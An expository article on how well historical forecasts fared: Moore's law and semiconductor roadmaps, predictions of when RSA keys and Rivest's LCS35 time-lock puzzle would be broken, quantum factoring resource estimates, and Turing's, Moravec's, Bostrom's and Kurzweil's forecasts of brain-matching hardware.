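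Intel's previous forecast had underestimated clock speeds. In 1989 the company predicted that the processor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz, but the roadmap's clock speed for 2001 was almost seven times higher. Both forecasts probably missed because Intel's engineers gave too much weight to the growth they had just seen, as the engineer in 1976 would have done when extrapolating from the Cray-1. The 1989 forecast extrapolated 20 years of data that included a flat period in the mid-1980s. The 2001 forecast was based on the 1990s, when clock speeds rose 50-fold after the switch to CMOS circuits.

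The roadmap's 2000 update included a scenario "without innovation" that came much closer than the official forecast. In it, clock speeds doubled only every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, which works out to 2.4 gigahertz in 2008, 3.4 in 2011 and 4.8 in 2014. The scenario was too low at first, since processors had reached 1.7 gigahertz by 2001, four years ahead of it. But its figure for 2011 was close to actual speeds, while the official roadmap was already far too high.

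Innovation remained plentiful after 2004, but little of it went into faster clocks. Gelsinger had recommended several other uses for the extra transistors, including more memory and more than one processor on each chip. He based the case for several processors on Pollack's rule, his colleague Fred Pollack's observation that a new processor design with twice the area of the old one runs only about 1.4 times as fast. Two copies of the old processor take up the same area and can do nearly twice as much work as one, at least on jobs such as handling many database transactions at once.

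Intel and its rival AMD took this approach once power became the limit, so makers of personal computers turned to parallel processing more than a decade after supercomputer builders had. Ordinary programmers then faced the parallel-programming problem that supercomputer users already had. Drawing partly on the roadmap's 2009 edition, the National Research Council expected single processors to become only twice as fast per decade after 2004, down from about a hundred times as fast per decade before. It estimated that by 2020 single processors would be about a thousand times slower than the old trend implied.

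### A prediction or a target

Moore's law may have held for so long partly because the industry treated it as a target. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) calls it a guiding principle for the semiconductor industry. If companies plan their factories around a doubling every two years, they help make the forecast come true.

The main argument for this view is that chipmaking needs coordination. A new generation of chips requires new lenses, masks, chemicals and test equipment from many suppliers, and a supplier who is ready two years before the others has spent money too early. A shared schedule prevents this. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap. Kahng states that the industry could not progress without such coordination. The roadmap also marked "red bricks", requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers and researchers could see where new work was needed.

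The history of the growth rate gives this argument some support. Mollick shows that Moore's law was a series of different laws in its first decade or so, as both the rate and the kind of chip it described changed. It then stayed stable for almost 20 years, while the industry was planning around it.

Moore's first forecast was nearly right before anyone used it as a target. Moore told Mollick that even in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his numbers. Mollick attributes much of the later stability to competition, and his main example is the 64K memory chip of around 1980. American companies tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the next generation of chips, and ran into delays. In earlier years the whole industry would have waited for them. This time Japanese companies, which had received about $250 million from their government for joint research,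 improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for memory chips.

The price of a memory chip fell quickly as production grew, so a company that came late had to sell at low prices while its costs were still high. Trying to skip ahead was risky too, as the Americans had found. Competition could therefore hold companies to a steady pace even if none of them cared about Moore's law.

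The early arrival of 130-nanometre lines also suggests that companies were racing each other, because chips should arrive on time if everyone simply follows the schedule. But the roadmap may have sped up the race, since it showed each company what it had to beat.

Clock speed provides the best evidence of how much a target can achieve. The same companies set targets for line widths and clock speeds in the same roadmap, and they had strong reasons to meet both, since customers paid for faster processors. They met the line-width targets but missed the clock-speed targets by a wide margin. EUV was similar, since the roadmap scheduled it for 2007 and it took until about 2019. A shared target can get an industry to do things on schedule when it already has at least one workable method, but in these two cases it couldn't make up for the lack of one.

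Part of the law's reputation also comes from how people presented the data. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that he had trouble finding products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. Leaving out simpler chips made sense because he was plotting that limit. But in 1977 his co-founder Robert Noyce used the graph in two widely read articles without that qualification, and readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth in the complexity of chips generally. Mollick writes that the curve would look much less regular with the missing years included.

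### Density, cost and clock speed today

Clock speeds have barely moved in 20 years. Even LineShine's processors run slightly below the roadmap's figure for 2001. Its designers could have chosen a faster clock, but many slower cores can do more work for the same power.

Transistor density is still rising, but more slowly. In 2011 the National Research Council expected density to keep growing at its 2011 pace for no more than another 10 to 15 years, until 2021 to 2026. This looks about right. According to *HPC Forecast*, new chip generations were already arriving less often as the industry approached "5 nanometres" (now a generation's name rather than a measured line width), and Moore's law was at or near its end.

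Cost has changed the most. The same article reports that the cost of a transistor is now flat or rising as features shrink. One reason is the price of a factory, which Gelsinger put at over $2 billion in 2001 and which has since risen to nearly $10 billion. Moore's original forecast was about the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component, and for decades smaller transistors were also cheaper. If they no longer are, the law in its 1965 form has ended, even though manufacturers can still fit more transistors on a chip.

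Companies such as AMD, Intel and Amazon now build some of their processors from chiplets, which are small chips combined in one package. A fault in a small chip ruins less silicon than one in a large chip, and parts that don't benefit from the newest process can use an older, cheaper one. Moore allowed for this in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions, packaged separately and then connected.

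## How well did people predict when codes could be broken?

Forecasts of when codes could be broken were good over a few years, as long as code-breakers kept using the same method. Longer forecasts often missed by a wide margin, mainly because someone found a better method, which no one could have foreseen from hardware trends.

Code-breaking is a good test of forecasting because mathematicians can estimate how many operations an attack needs, and a success has a date and is easy to check. When nobody reports a success, the result is harder to interpret, because the code may be too hard to break, nobody may have paid for a serious attempt, or an intelligence agency may have broken it and kept quiet.

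### RSA keys

Most public forecasts are about RSA, the encryption method that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. A user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting the message requires the primes. Recovering the primes from the product is called factoring, and the work grows quickly with the length of the product. Wagstaff notes in *Integer factorization* that nobody has proved that breaking RSA requires factoring, but factoring is the obvious way to do it.

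The simplest way to factor 8,051 is to divide it by every prime in turn until 83 works. A quicker way is to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The best modern methods extend this idea by combining millions of smaller results to build two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the key.

### The 40-quadrillion-year estimate

Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public in his August 1977 Scientific American column, *A new kind of cipher*. He reported Ronald Rivest's estimate that factoring a product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers. RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first reader to decode a message encrypted with a 129-digit key, now called RSA-129. They acknowledged that someone might discover a fast way to factor such numbers, but thought it extremely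 unlikely.

Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored RSA-129 in April 1994 and named their paper after the decoded message, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. They used the quadratic sieve, a method from the early 1980s. It suits volunteers because each computer can search for partial results, called relations, without waiting for the others. About 600 people used more than 1,600 machines to find relations and emailed them in over just under 220 days. A parallel computer then took 45 hours to find a combination of them that gave the factors.

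Rivest did not underestimate hardware. He assumed a computer that could multiply two 125-digit numbers, divide the product by a third and keep the remainder, in one nanosecond. In 1994, Atkins and colleagues rated such a machine at about three million MIPS and still found it hard to imagine. They estimated that their own computation took 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is a year's work at one MIPS. If it took 5,000, their computers together averaged about 8,300 MIPS, or 1/360 of the speed Rivest assumed.

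He miscalculated the number of operations. At one per nanosecond, 40 quadrillion years allows 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications. Rivest doesn't remember where his figure came from, but the fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 was probably John Pollard's "rho" method. It needs about 4√*p* multiplications to find a prime factor *p*, which for a 63-digit prime is at most 1.3 × 10³². Atkins and colleagues therefore suspect that he used this method and miscounted the zeros.

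| Reason for the difference between 1977 estimate and 1994 result | Effect on the time needed |
|---|---|
| Probable extra zero in the estimate | 10 times shorter |
| Better factoring methods | About 2 × 10¹⁸ times shorter |
| Slower hardware than Rivest assumed | About 360 times longer |
| All three together | About 7 × 10¹⁶ times shorter |

The figure for better methods is rough, because the speed of the quadratic sieve depends heavily on a computer's memory, which a MIPS rating doesn't measure. But no plausible correction would change the conclusion, because the same volunteers would have needed more than a quintillion years with the rho method.

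Comparing the volunteers' computers with the one-MIPS VAX-11/780 of the late 1970s separates the effect of using more machines from that of using faster ones. The 1,600 machines did about 80% of the search, so each contributed about four MIPS on average. Many were faster but ran only at night or at weekends. Compared with one VAX, the number of machines gave a factor of 1,600 and their individual speed a factor of about four.

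The mathematician Richard Guy also underestimated future factoring methods. In 1976 he wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before the end of the century. By 2000 people routinely factored 100-digit numbers.

### Forecasts with a known method

Forecasts became much more accurate once the quadratic sieve was in use. After factoring a 116-digit number took 400 MIPS-years, researchers predicted that a 120-digit number would take 950, and it took 825. Extrapolating from that result gave 4,200 MIPS-years for RSA-129, which is within the range given for the actual effort.

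The volunteers' organizers nearly made a bad forecast during the project. In December 1993, they fitted a quadratic curve to their progress, which implied that they would need over 13 million relations instead of the eight million they had planned for. They then noticed that progress was speeding up faster than a quadratic. A steeper curve predicted 8.15 million, close to the 8.2 million they ended up needing.

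Atkins and colleagues next made a forecast for 512-bit keys, which have 155 digits and were in common use. They estimated that breaking one with the quadratic sieve would take at least 500,000 MIPS-years. But they expected a newer method, the number field sieve, to replace the quadratic sieve, and concluded that an organization with a few million dollars could break such a key in a few months.

In August 1999 a team coordinated from Amsterdam factored the 512-bit key RSA-155 with the number field sieve. According to *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (Brent, 2000), the search took 3.7 months and about 8,000 MIPS-years. The new method had therefore cut the work at least 60-fold. Over the same five years, computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become about 12 times faster.

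### Brent's line

Brent also extrapolated the record for the largest number factored. His reasoning was that the number field sieve takes a time of roughly

**exp(*c* × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))**

to factor a number *N*, where *c* is a constant. If computing power grows by a fixed percentage each year, the exponent can rise by a fixed amount each year. It depends mostly on the cube root of the number of digits, so that cube root should rise in a straight line. Fitting the line to records from 1964 to 2000 gave:

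**cube root of the number of digits = (year − 1928.6) ÷ 13.24**

For 155 digits the cube root is 5.37, so the year is 13.24 × 5.37 + 1928.6, or late 1999. The table applies the formula to other keys. (The number in a key's name usually counts decimal digits, but in RSA-768 it counts bits.)

| Key | Digits | Date from the formula | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | Mid-1995 | April 1994 |
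| RSA-155 | 155 | Late 1999 | August 1999 |
| RSA-768 | 232 | End of 2009 | December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | Late 2010 | December 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | Start of 2012 | February 2020 |
| A 1,024-bit key | 309 | Early 2018 | No public success by October 2026 |

Brent fitted the line to records that included RSA-129 and RSA-155, so only the later rows test it. The forecast for RSA-768 was almost exactly right ten years ahead. The forecast date for RSA-250 was only two years later, which turned out to be eight years too early. The record grew by 7.5 digits a year between RSA-155 and RSA-768, but by 1.8 digits a year between RSA-768 and RSA-250.

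Brent had given a reason to expect a slowdown. He calculated that Moore's law alone would add three to four digits a year, while his line implied six or seven. The rest had to come from better algorithms, and he thought the recent improvements were unlikely to be repeated. Growth of three to four digits a year from 1999 would have put the record between 217 and 237 digits in early 2020. His line gave 331, much further from the actual 250.

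Why the line stayed accurate until 2009 is less obvious. RSA-768 needed about 6,000 times as much work as RSA-155, according to the running-time formula. Doubling every 18 months would have made computers about 120 times as fast by then, so better software and more machines probably accounted for the remaining factor of 50. The line's accuracy may have been luck, since Brent's reasoning didn't require people to keep using more machines.

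RSA-250 needed only about six times as much work as RSA-768. Computers improved more slowly after clock speeds stalled, but the computing power a fixed budget could buy probably still rose more than sixfold in ten years. Software also improved. In *RSA-240 Factored*, Schneier (2019) quotes the record-setting team on a test involving a closely related problem, the discrete logarithm. On the same type of computer, the main search for a 240-digit problem took 25% less time than an earlier team's search for a 232-digit one. By the formula it should have taken about twice as long, so the newer software was roughly three times as fast.

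The teams therefore probably used a smaller share of the available computing power than before. They had little reason to do more, because many users were moving to 2,048-bit keys and a slightly longer record would be almost no evidence of how safe those keys were. Brent's line implicitly depended on people continuing to try as hard as they had in the past.

Two other ways of predicting when 1,024-bit keys would be broken did no better. In 2007, after researchers had factored a 307-digit number whose special form made it easier, Arjen Lenstra noted in Schneier's *307-Digit Number Factored* that an ordinary 155-digit number had been factored nine years after a special one. He declined to make a prediction, but another nine-year gap would have meant 2016. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports that the researchers who factored RSA-768 considered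 a 1,024-bit key about 1,000 times harder. That is ten doublings of computing power, which at 18 months each would take 15 years, until the end of 2024.

Alongside his line, Brent made a more cautious forecast that 1,024-bit keys should stay secure for at least 15 years, unless someone found a better algorithm or built a practical quantum computer. As far as is publicly known, he was right. But these keys are not safe today against a government willing to spend heavily, and standards bodies have long told users to replace them.

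### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

Volunteers could divide up the search for RSA-129's factors, but in 1999 Rivest designed a puzzle that nobody could speed up by adding computers. He made it for a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Laboratory for Computer Science and named it LCS35 after the laboratory's 35th anniversary. A solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a published number *n* and keeps the remainder, then repeats the process on the remainder, for about 80 trillion squarings in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before. The only known shortcut requires the prime factors of *n*, which Rivest kept secret.

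Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he chose the number of squarings by estimating that a Java program in 1999 could do 3,000 a second. Based on the semiconductor industry's roadmaps, he assumed that this speed would rise 13-fold by 2012, at 22% a year, and another fivefold after that, at 7.5% a year. ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages: 48. Ron Rivest's timelock cryptogram* (2017) adds that he imagined someone computing continuously for 35 years and buying a new computer every year.

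Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle in April 2019, after 20 years instead of the expected 35. *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* reports that he used a single core of an ordinary processor. The computation took three years and three months, according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A team using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for a particular task, also solved it in May 2019, after two months of computation.

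The running times give the speeds each solver must have reached:

| | Squarings per second |
|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 |
| Rivest's forecast for 2017 | About 57,000 |
| Rivest's forecast for 2034 | About 195,000 |
| Fabrot's processor core | About 780,000 |
| The second team's FPGA | About 15 million |

Rivest was right that nobody would find a way to do the squarings in parallel, but he misjudged how long each one would take. Fabrot's core was 260 times as fast as the Java program, although processor clock speeds rose less than tenfold between 1999 and 2019. Most of the gain must have come from doing more arithmetic in each clock cycle and using software better suited to the task than Java.

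The FPGA went further because squaring a very long number takes many small multiplications, which a special circuit can do at the same time. The puzzle only prevented solvers from working on two squarings at once. Rivest's forecast covered only ordinary computers, not chips built for the job.

The 35-year schedule also depended little on an early start. In Rivest's own model, the computer does only about five trillion squarings in the first 13 years, and it could do that many in less than a year at the speed he forecast for 2034. A solver could therefore start 13 years late and finish less than a year behind schedule. Fabrot did not start until about 2016.

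Rivest judged his forecast to be within a factor of two, which is fair if we count calendar years. But he underestimated computing speed by a factor of about 14 for Fabrot's core and over 200 for the FPGA. His replacement puzzle has 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years. Solving it in 15 years would require an average speed about ten times that of the 2019 FPGA, so this time the estimate allows for special hardware.

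### Quantum computers

In 1994, the year that volunteers factored RSA-129, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, to find how many terms a certain sequence of remainders goes through before it repeats, from which an ordinary computer can work out the factors. The time needed grows only as a power of the key's length, so longer keys give much less protection than they do against ordinary computers.

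Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many physical qubits to get one reliable "logical" qubit. Published estimates of the machine needed to break a 2,048-bit key depend heavily on how many physical qubits each logical qubit requires. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), these estimates fell from about a billion physical qubits in 2010 to about a million in 2025, which is a halving every 18 months.

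In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), Gidney and Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million qubits running for 8 hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025), Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week.

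Part of this 20-fold reduction came from a program that needs fewer logical qubits. The 2019 design uses about 6,200 and the 2025 design uses 1,399, a factor of 4.4. In exchange, the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, rises from about 2.6 billion to 6.5 billion. The remaining factor of about 4.5 came mainly from making each logical qubit out of fewer physical ones.

Estimates published in 2026 are lower still, but they assume different machines.

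| Design | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting grid, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Superconducting grid, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| "Pinnacle" superconducting design | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Modular atomic processor, May 2026 | About 500,000 | – |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits, faster version | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

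The last two rows come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to suppress bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error. The lower figure is for cat qubits that suppress bit-flips almost perfectly, and the paper gives about 45,000 qubits for a less favourable case.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly. The Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, with wiring that can't be laid out flat, and relies on error-correcting codes that researchers have not yet tested thoroughly in simulation. These demands could make a smaller machine harder to build than a larger, simpler one.

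A machine with few qubits can also be too slow to be practical. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the lowest qubit count of all, but atomic qubits are slow. It compares published designs, including one with 98,000 qubits that takes a month if each error-correction cycle lasts a microsecond. A version with 1.1 million qubits takes a year with cycles of a millisecond, which are more typical of atoms.

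These papers estimate only how much hardware breaking a code needs, and none forecasts a date. In 2000, Brent considered it unclear whether anyone would ever build a large enough quantum computer. The modular-processor paper now places Shor's algorithm in the near future, without giving a year.

A code can be broken sooner if the size of quantum computer needed to break it falls, just as better software brings the date forward for ordinary computers. If the largest usable quantum computer is a thousand times too small and doubles in size every two years, the wait is 20 years with a fixed requirement, but less than nine if the requirement keeps halving every 18 months. A forecast based only on hardware would put the break more than a decade too late, much as Rivest's 1977 forecast did by a far larger margin.

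The requirement probably can't keep falling at that rate for long. If the cat-qubit design needs about as many logical qubits as Gidney's, it already uses only about 16 physical qubits for each one, and error correction will always need some extra physical qubits. Further large savings would have to come from an algorithm that needs fewer logical qubits.

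## How did forecasts of brain-matching hardware turn out?

Most of the predicted hardware arrived within a few years of its forecast date, but human-level ability did not arrive with it. Forecasts of this kind combine the claim that a given amount of computing will exist by a certain year with the claim that a machine with that much computing will be able to do what a brain does.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

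The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) proposed what we now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would imitate a person so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

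That much storage is 125 megabytes. In July 2001 Apple (2001) offered a $2,499 desktop computer with 128 megabytes of memory, so ordinary buyers could get the amount Turing predicted almost exactly on schedule. Laboratories had it much earlier, since the Cray-2 of 1985 could have more than ten times as much.

Turing thought the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Apple (2000) advertised a desktop that did up to 7 billion calculations a second, over a million times the speed of the earliest electronic computers.

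The programs of 2000 still failed. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, Moor (2001) considered the prediction disproved by the 2000 contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that simple lines of questioning exposed every program entered in the 1990s. It also dismisses several later claims of success, including one based on a 2014 contest in which a program fooled 33% of the judges, because the trials were too small.

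Larger trials came with large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing. Jones and Bergen (2023) reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its games. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported a figure of 54% in a second trial, which used five-minute conversations. But each interrogator in that trial spoke to only one partner, either a person or a program, which is easier for the program than Turing's game.

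In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in Turing's three-player format with 284 participants. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time.

Turing's threshold is much lower, at 30% of games won by the machine. Without the invented personality, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B won 38%. Both fell just short of 30% among the students in the trial and did better among the paid online participants. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, won 23%, so meeting Turing's threshold is weak evidence of intelligence.

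By this test, Turing's forecast of ability came true about 25 years late. However, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that no reported test has followed his specifications. It also notes that in 1952 he predicted that a machine would take at least 100 years to pass an unrestricted test, so no earlier than 2052.

Turing expected programming to be the main difficulty. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He preferred the idea of writing a simple "child" program and teaching it.

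Programs that learn eventually succeeded, but they needed far more hardware than Turing expected. LLaMA-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they fill 6.5 trillion bits, about 6,500 times the billion bits Turing allowed. Producing one word, or part of one, takes roughly two operations per number, or 800 billion operations, so a computer doing 3,000 operations a second would need more than eight years for each one. Someone may still find a program that passes the test in 125 megabytes, but so far Turing seems to have underestimated how much hardware the task needed, though he correctly predicted when the hardware he specified would be available.

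### Moravec's four forecasts

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revised his forecast of brain-matching hardware three times in about 25 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple vision in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec instead estimated the brain's speed, at about a trillion switching operations a second.

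| Made | Operations per second | Assumed budget | Due | When the hardware existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A few billion dollars, as in the Apollo programme | About 1984 | 1997 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A weapons laboratory's supercomputer | About 2000 | 1997 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020–2030 | By 2017 (32-bit) |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | About 2030 | About 2025 (16-bit) |

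The first forecast assumed a project that nobody funded, so it would be unfair to call it 13 years wrong. Moravec wanted to connect a million small computers, each doing a million operations a second. At the Macintosh's 1984 price of about $5,000 per MIPS, a million MIPS would have cost $5 billion, so his budget was about right. Connecting and programming the machines would have been much harder. Three years later, the parallel computer that won Karp's bet had only 1,024 processors.

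The second forecast was about three years too pessimistic. The first teraflop machine, ASCI Red, belonged to a weapons laboratory, which used it to simulate nuclear weapons rather than brains.

The forecast date slipped 46 years between 1974 and the late 1990s, mostly because Moravec lowered the budget. Cutting it from $3 billion to $1,000 requires computing to become three million times cheaper, which takes 21.5 doublings, or 32 years at 18 months each. Raising the requirement a hundredfold adds ten years. The underlying hardware trend hardly changed, so the dates alone give the wrong impression of why the forecast kept slipping.

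### The retina calculation

Moravec based the later estimates on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand its job fairly well, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumes that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. He then scales up by volume, taking the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina:

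**retina = 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS**

**brain = 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS**

The first line is fairly solid, because engineers have written such programs and counted their instructions. The second assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Anders Sandberg questioned this assumption in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointing out that the retina is flat and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network.

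Sandberg also preferred to scale by the number of neurons, and the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too low, but his ratio implies that it is ten or a hundred times too high. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because one large neuron or several small ones could have evolved to do the same work. His own mid-1980s estimate of 10¹³, however, had used neuron counts.

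Sandberg's other estimate was higher. He counted about 10¹⁴ links between groups of neurons in the cortex, each carrying 100 signals a second. If each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, 100 times Moravec's figure.

Whether Moravec's $1,000 machine exists today depends on numerical precision. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card with a list price of $999 in 2025, has these peak speeds:

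| Arithmetic | Peak speed (teraflops) | Share of Moravec's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, matrix units | At least 113 | Over 100% |
| 32-bit | 56 | 56% |
| 64-bit | 0.9 | Under 1% |

The card also needs a computer to run in, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025, which roughly covers the card and the computer. The 16-bit figure is reasonable because images usually store brightness in 8 bits and finding edges doesn't take much precision. By that figure, Moravec's forecast came true about five years early.

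His MIPS figure, however, was for ordinary programs on a general-purpose processor. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each finishing four instructions per cycle at 5 gigahertz, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of what he wanted. The graphics card gets its speed by doing the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits edge detection and neural networks but not every program.

Memory is even further behind. Moravec thought the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, store about 100 million megabytes, and that a brain-like machine needed as much memory. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, less than 1/6,000 of that amount. Moravec also observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for every instruction per second, but the RTX 5080 has about one byte for every 7,000 16-bit operations per second.

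### Bostrom's range and Kurzweil's dates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately:

**10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second**

He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, and assumed a doubling time of 12 to 18 months. This gave him 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper bound.

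Both ranges were correct. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005. China's Sunway TaihuLight passed 10¹⁷ by peak speed in 2016, and America's Summit passed it on Linpack in 2018, both with 64-bit arithmetic. The record doubled about every 14 or 15 months over both periods, near the middle of the range Bostrom assumed. He also warned against relying on Moore's law for more than about 15 years, and growth in record speed did slow after 2013.

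He thought AI laboratories would get hardware equal to his lower bound within another ten years, which was also about right. In 2016 Nvidia began selling the DGX-1, a $129,000 server with a peak of 170 teraflops on 16-bit numbers.

His software forecast was much worse. His "wild guess" was that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them. No human-level AI appeared that year, and he reported no major breakthrough in his 2005 and 2008 postscripts.

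A breakthrough came in 2012 from backpropagation, a method Bostrom had largely dismissed. It trains an artificial neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting that connection slightly. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used it on two graphics cards to train a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, which easily won a leading image-recognition contest. The large language models that later passed Turing's threshold also learned by backpropagation.

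Bostrom's paper sets out a case for expecting superhuman AI by 2033, a date that hasn't passed yet. In 2008 he clarified that he gave that outcome a probability of less than 50%.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published more specific dates in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and $1,000 computers by about 2019. His forecasts aren't independent of Moravec's. Moravec's data is among the listed sources for "Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century", a chart of computing per $1,000 in Kurzweil's 2005 book.

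The supercomputer Kurzweil forecast arrived two or three years late. The $1,000 computer he forecast still doesn't exist. Even with 16-bit arithmetic, an RTX 5080 is about 100 times too slow, and closing that gap would take another 13 years if computing per dollar doubled every two years.

He may still have been too cautious about what computers would be able to do. He expected one to pass the Turing test by 2029, and a program passed a five-minute version in 2025. That doesn't settle a bet he made in 2002, which requires interviews lasting hours. But if a program passes the longer test by 2029, computers will have reached that ability on his schedule without the cheap hardware he expected ten years earlier.

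The table compares the main brain estimates with the year when the record Linpack speed first passed each one.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² | 1997 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, by neuron count | 10¹³ | 2002 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | Retina, by volume | 10¹⁴ | 2005 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of neurons | 10¹⁶ | 2011 |
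| Kurzweil, 1999 | Calculations per connection | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2013 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Every neuron separately | 10¹⁷ | 2018 |
| Bostrom, 2005 | Detailed simulation of neurons | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Not yet |

Bostrom derived the last figure from Blue Brain, a Swiss project that planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail. He presented it as a possible upper limit, since a working mind may not need that much biological detail. Even LineShine would have to be about nine times faster to reach that figure.

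### Thirty years at one MIPS

In the 1990s Moravec had to explain why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so much. He answered that AI researchers hadn't benefited from the improvement. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the computers running AI programs stayed at about one MIPS.

| Period | Typical AI computer | Approximate price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
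| 1960s | PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Under 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

Military funding for AI declined in the 1970s as the Vietnam War ended, and the number of research groups later grew. Moravec (1998) explains in *The big freeze* that laboratories bought more and cheaper machines, which used up all the gains in efficiency. Habit also contributed, since many researchers still believed that the early computers should have been powerful enough.

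By 1990 prices could hardly fall further, so improvements went into speed instead. AI programs typically had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil* gives 1,000 MIPS for 2000, which matches one retina on Moravec's scale. He thought the extra power was why robots and speech recognizers had begun to work in those years.

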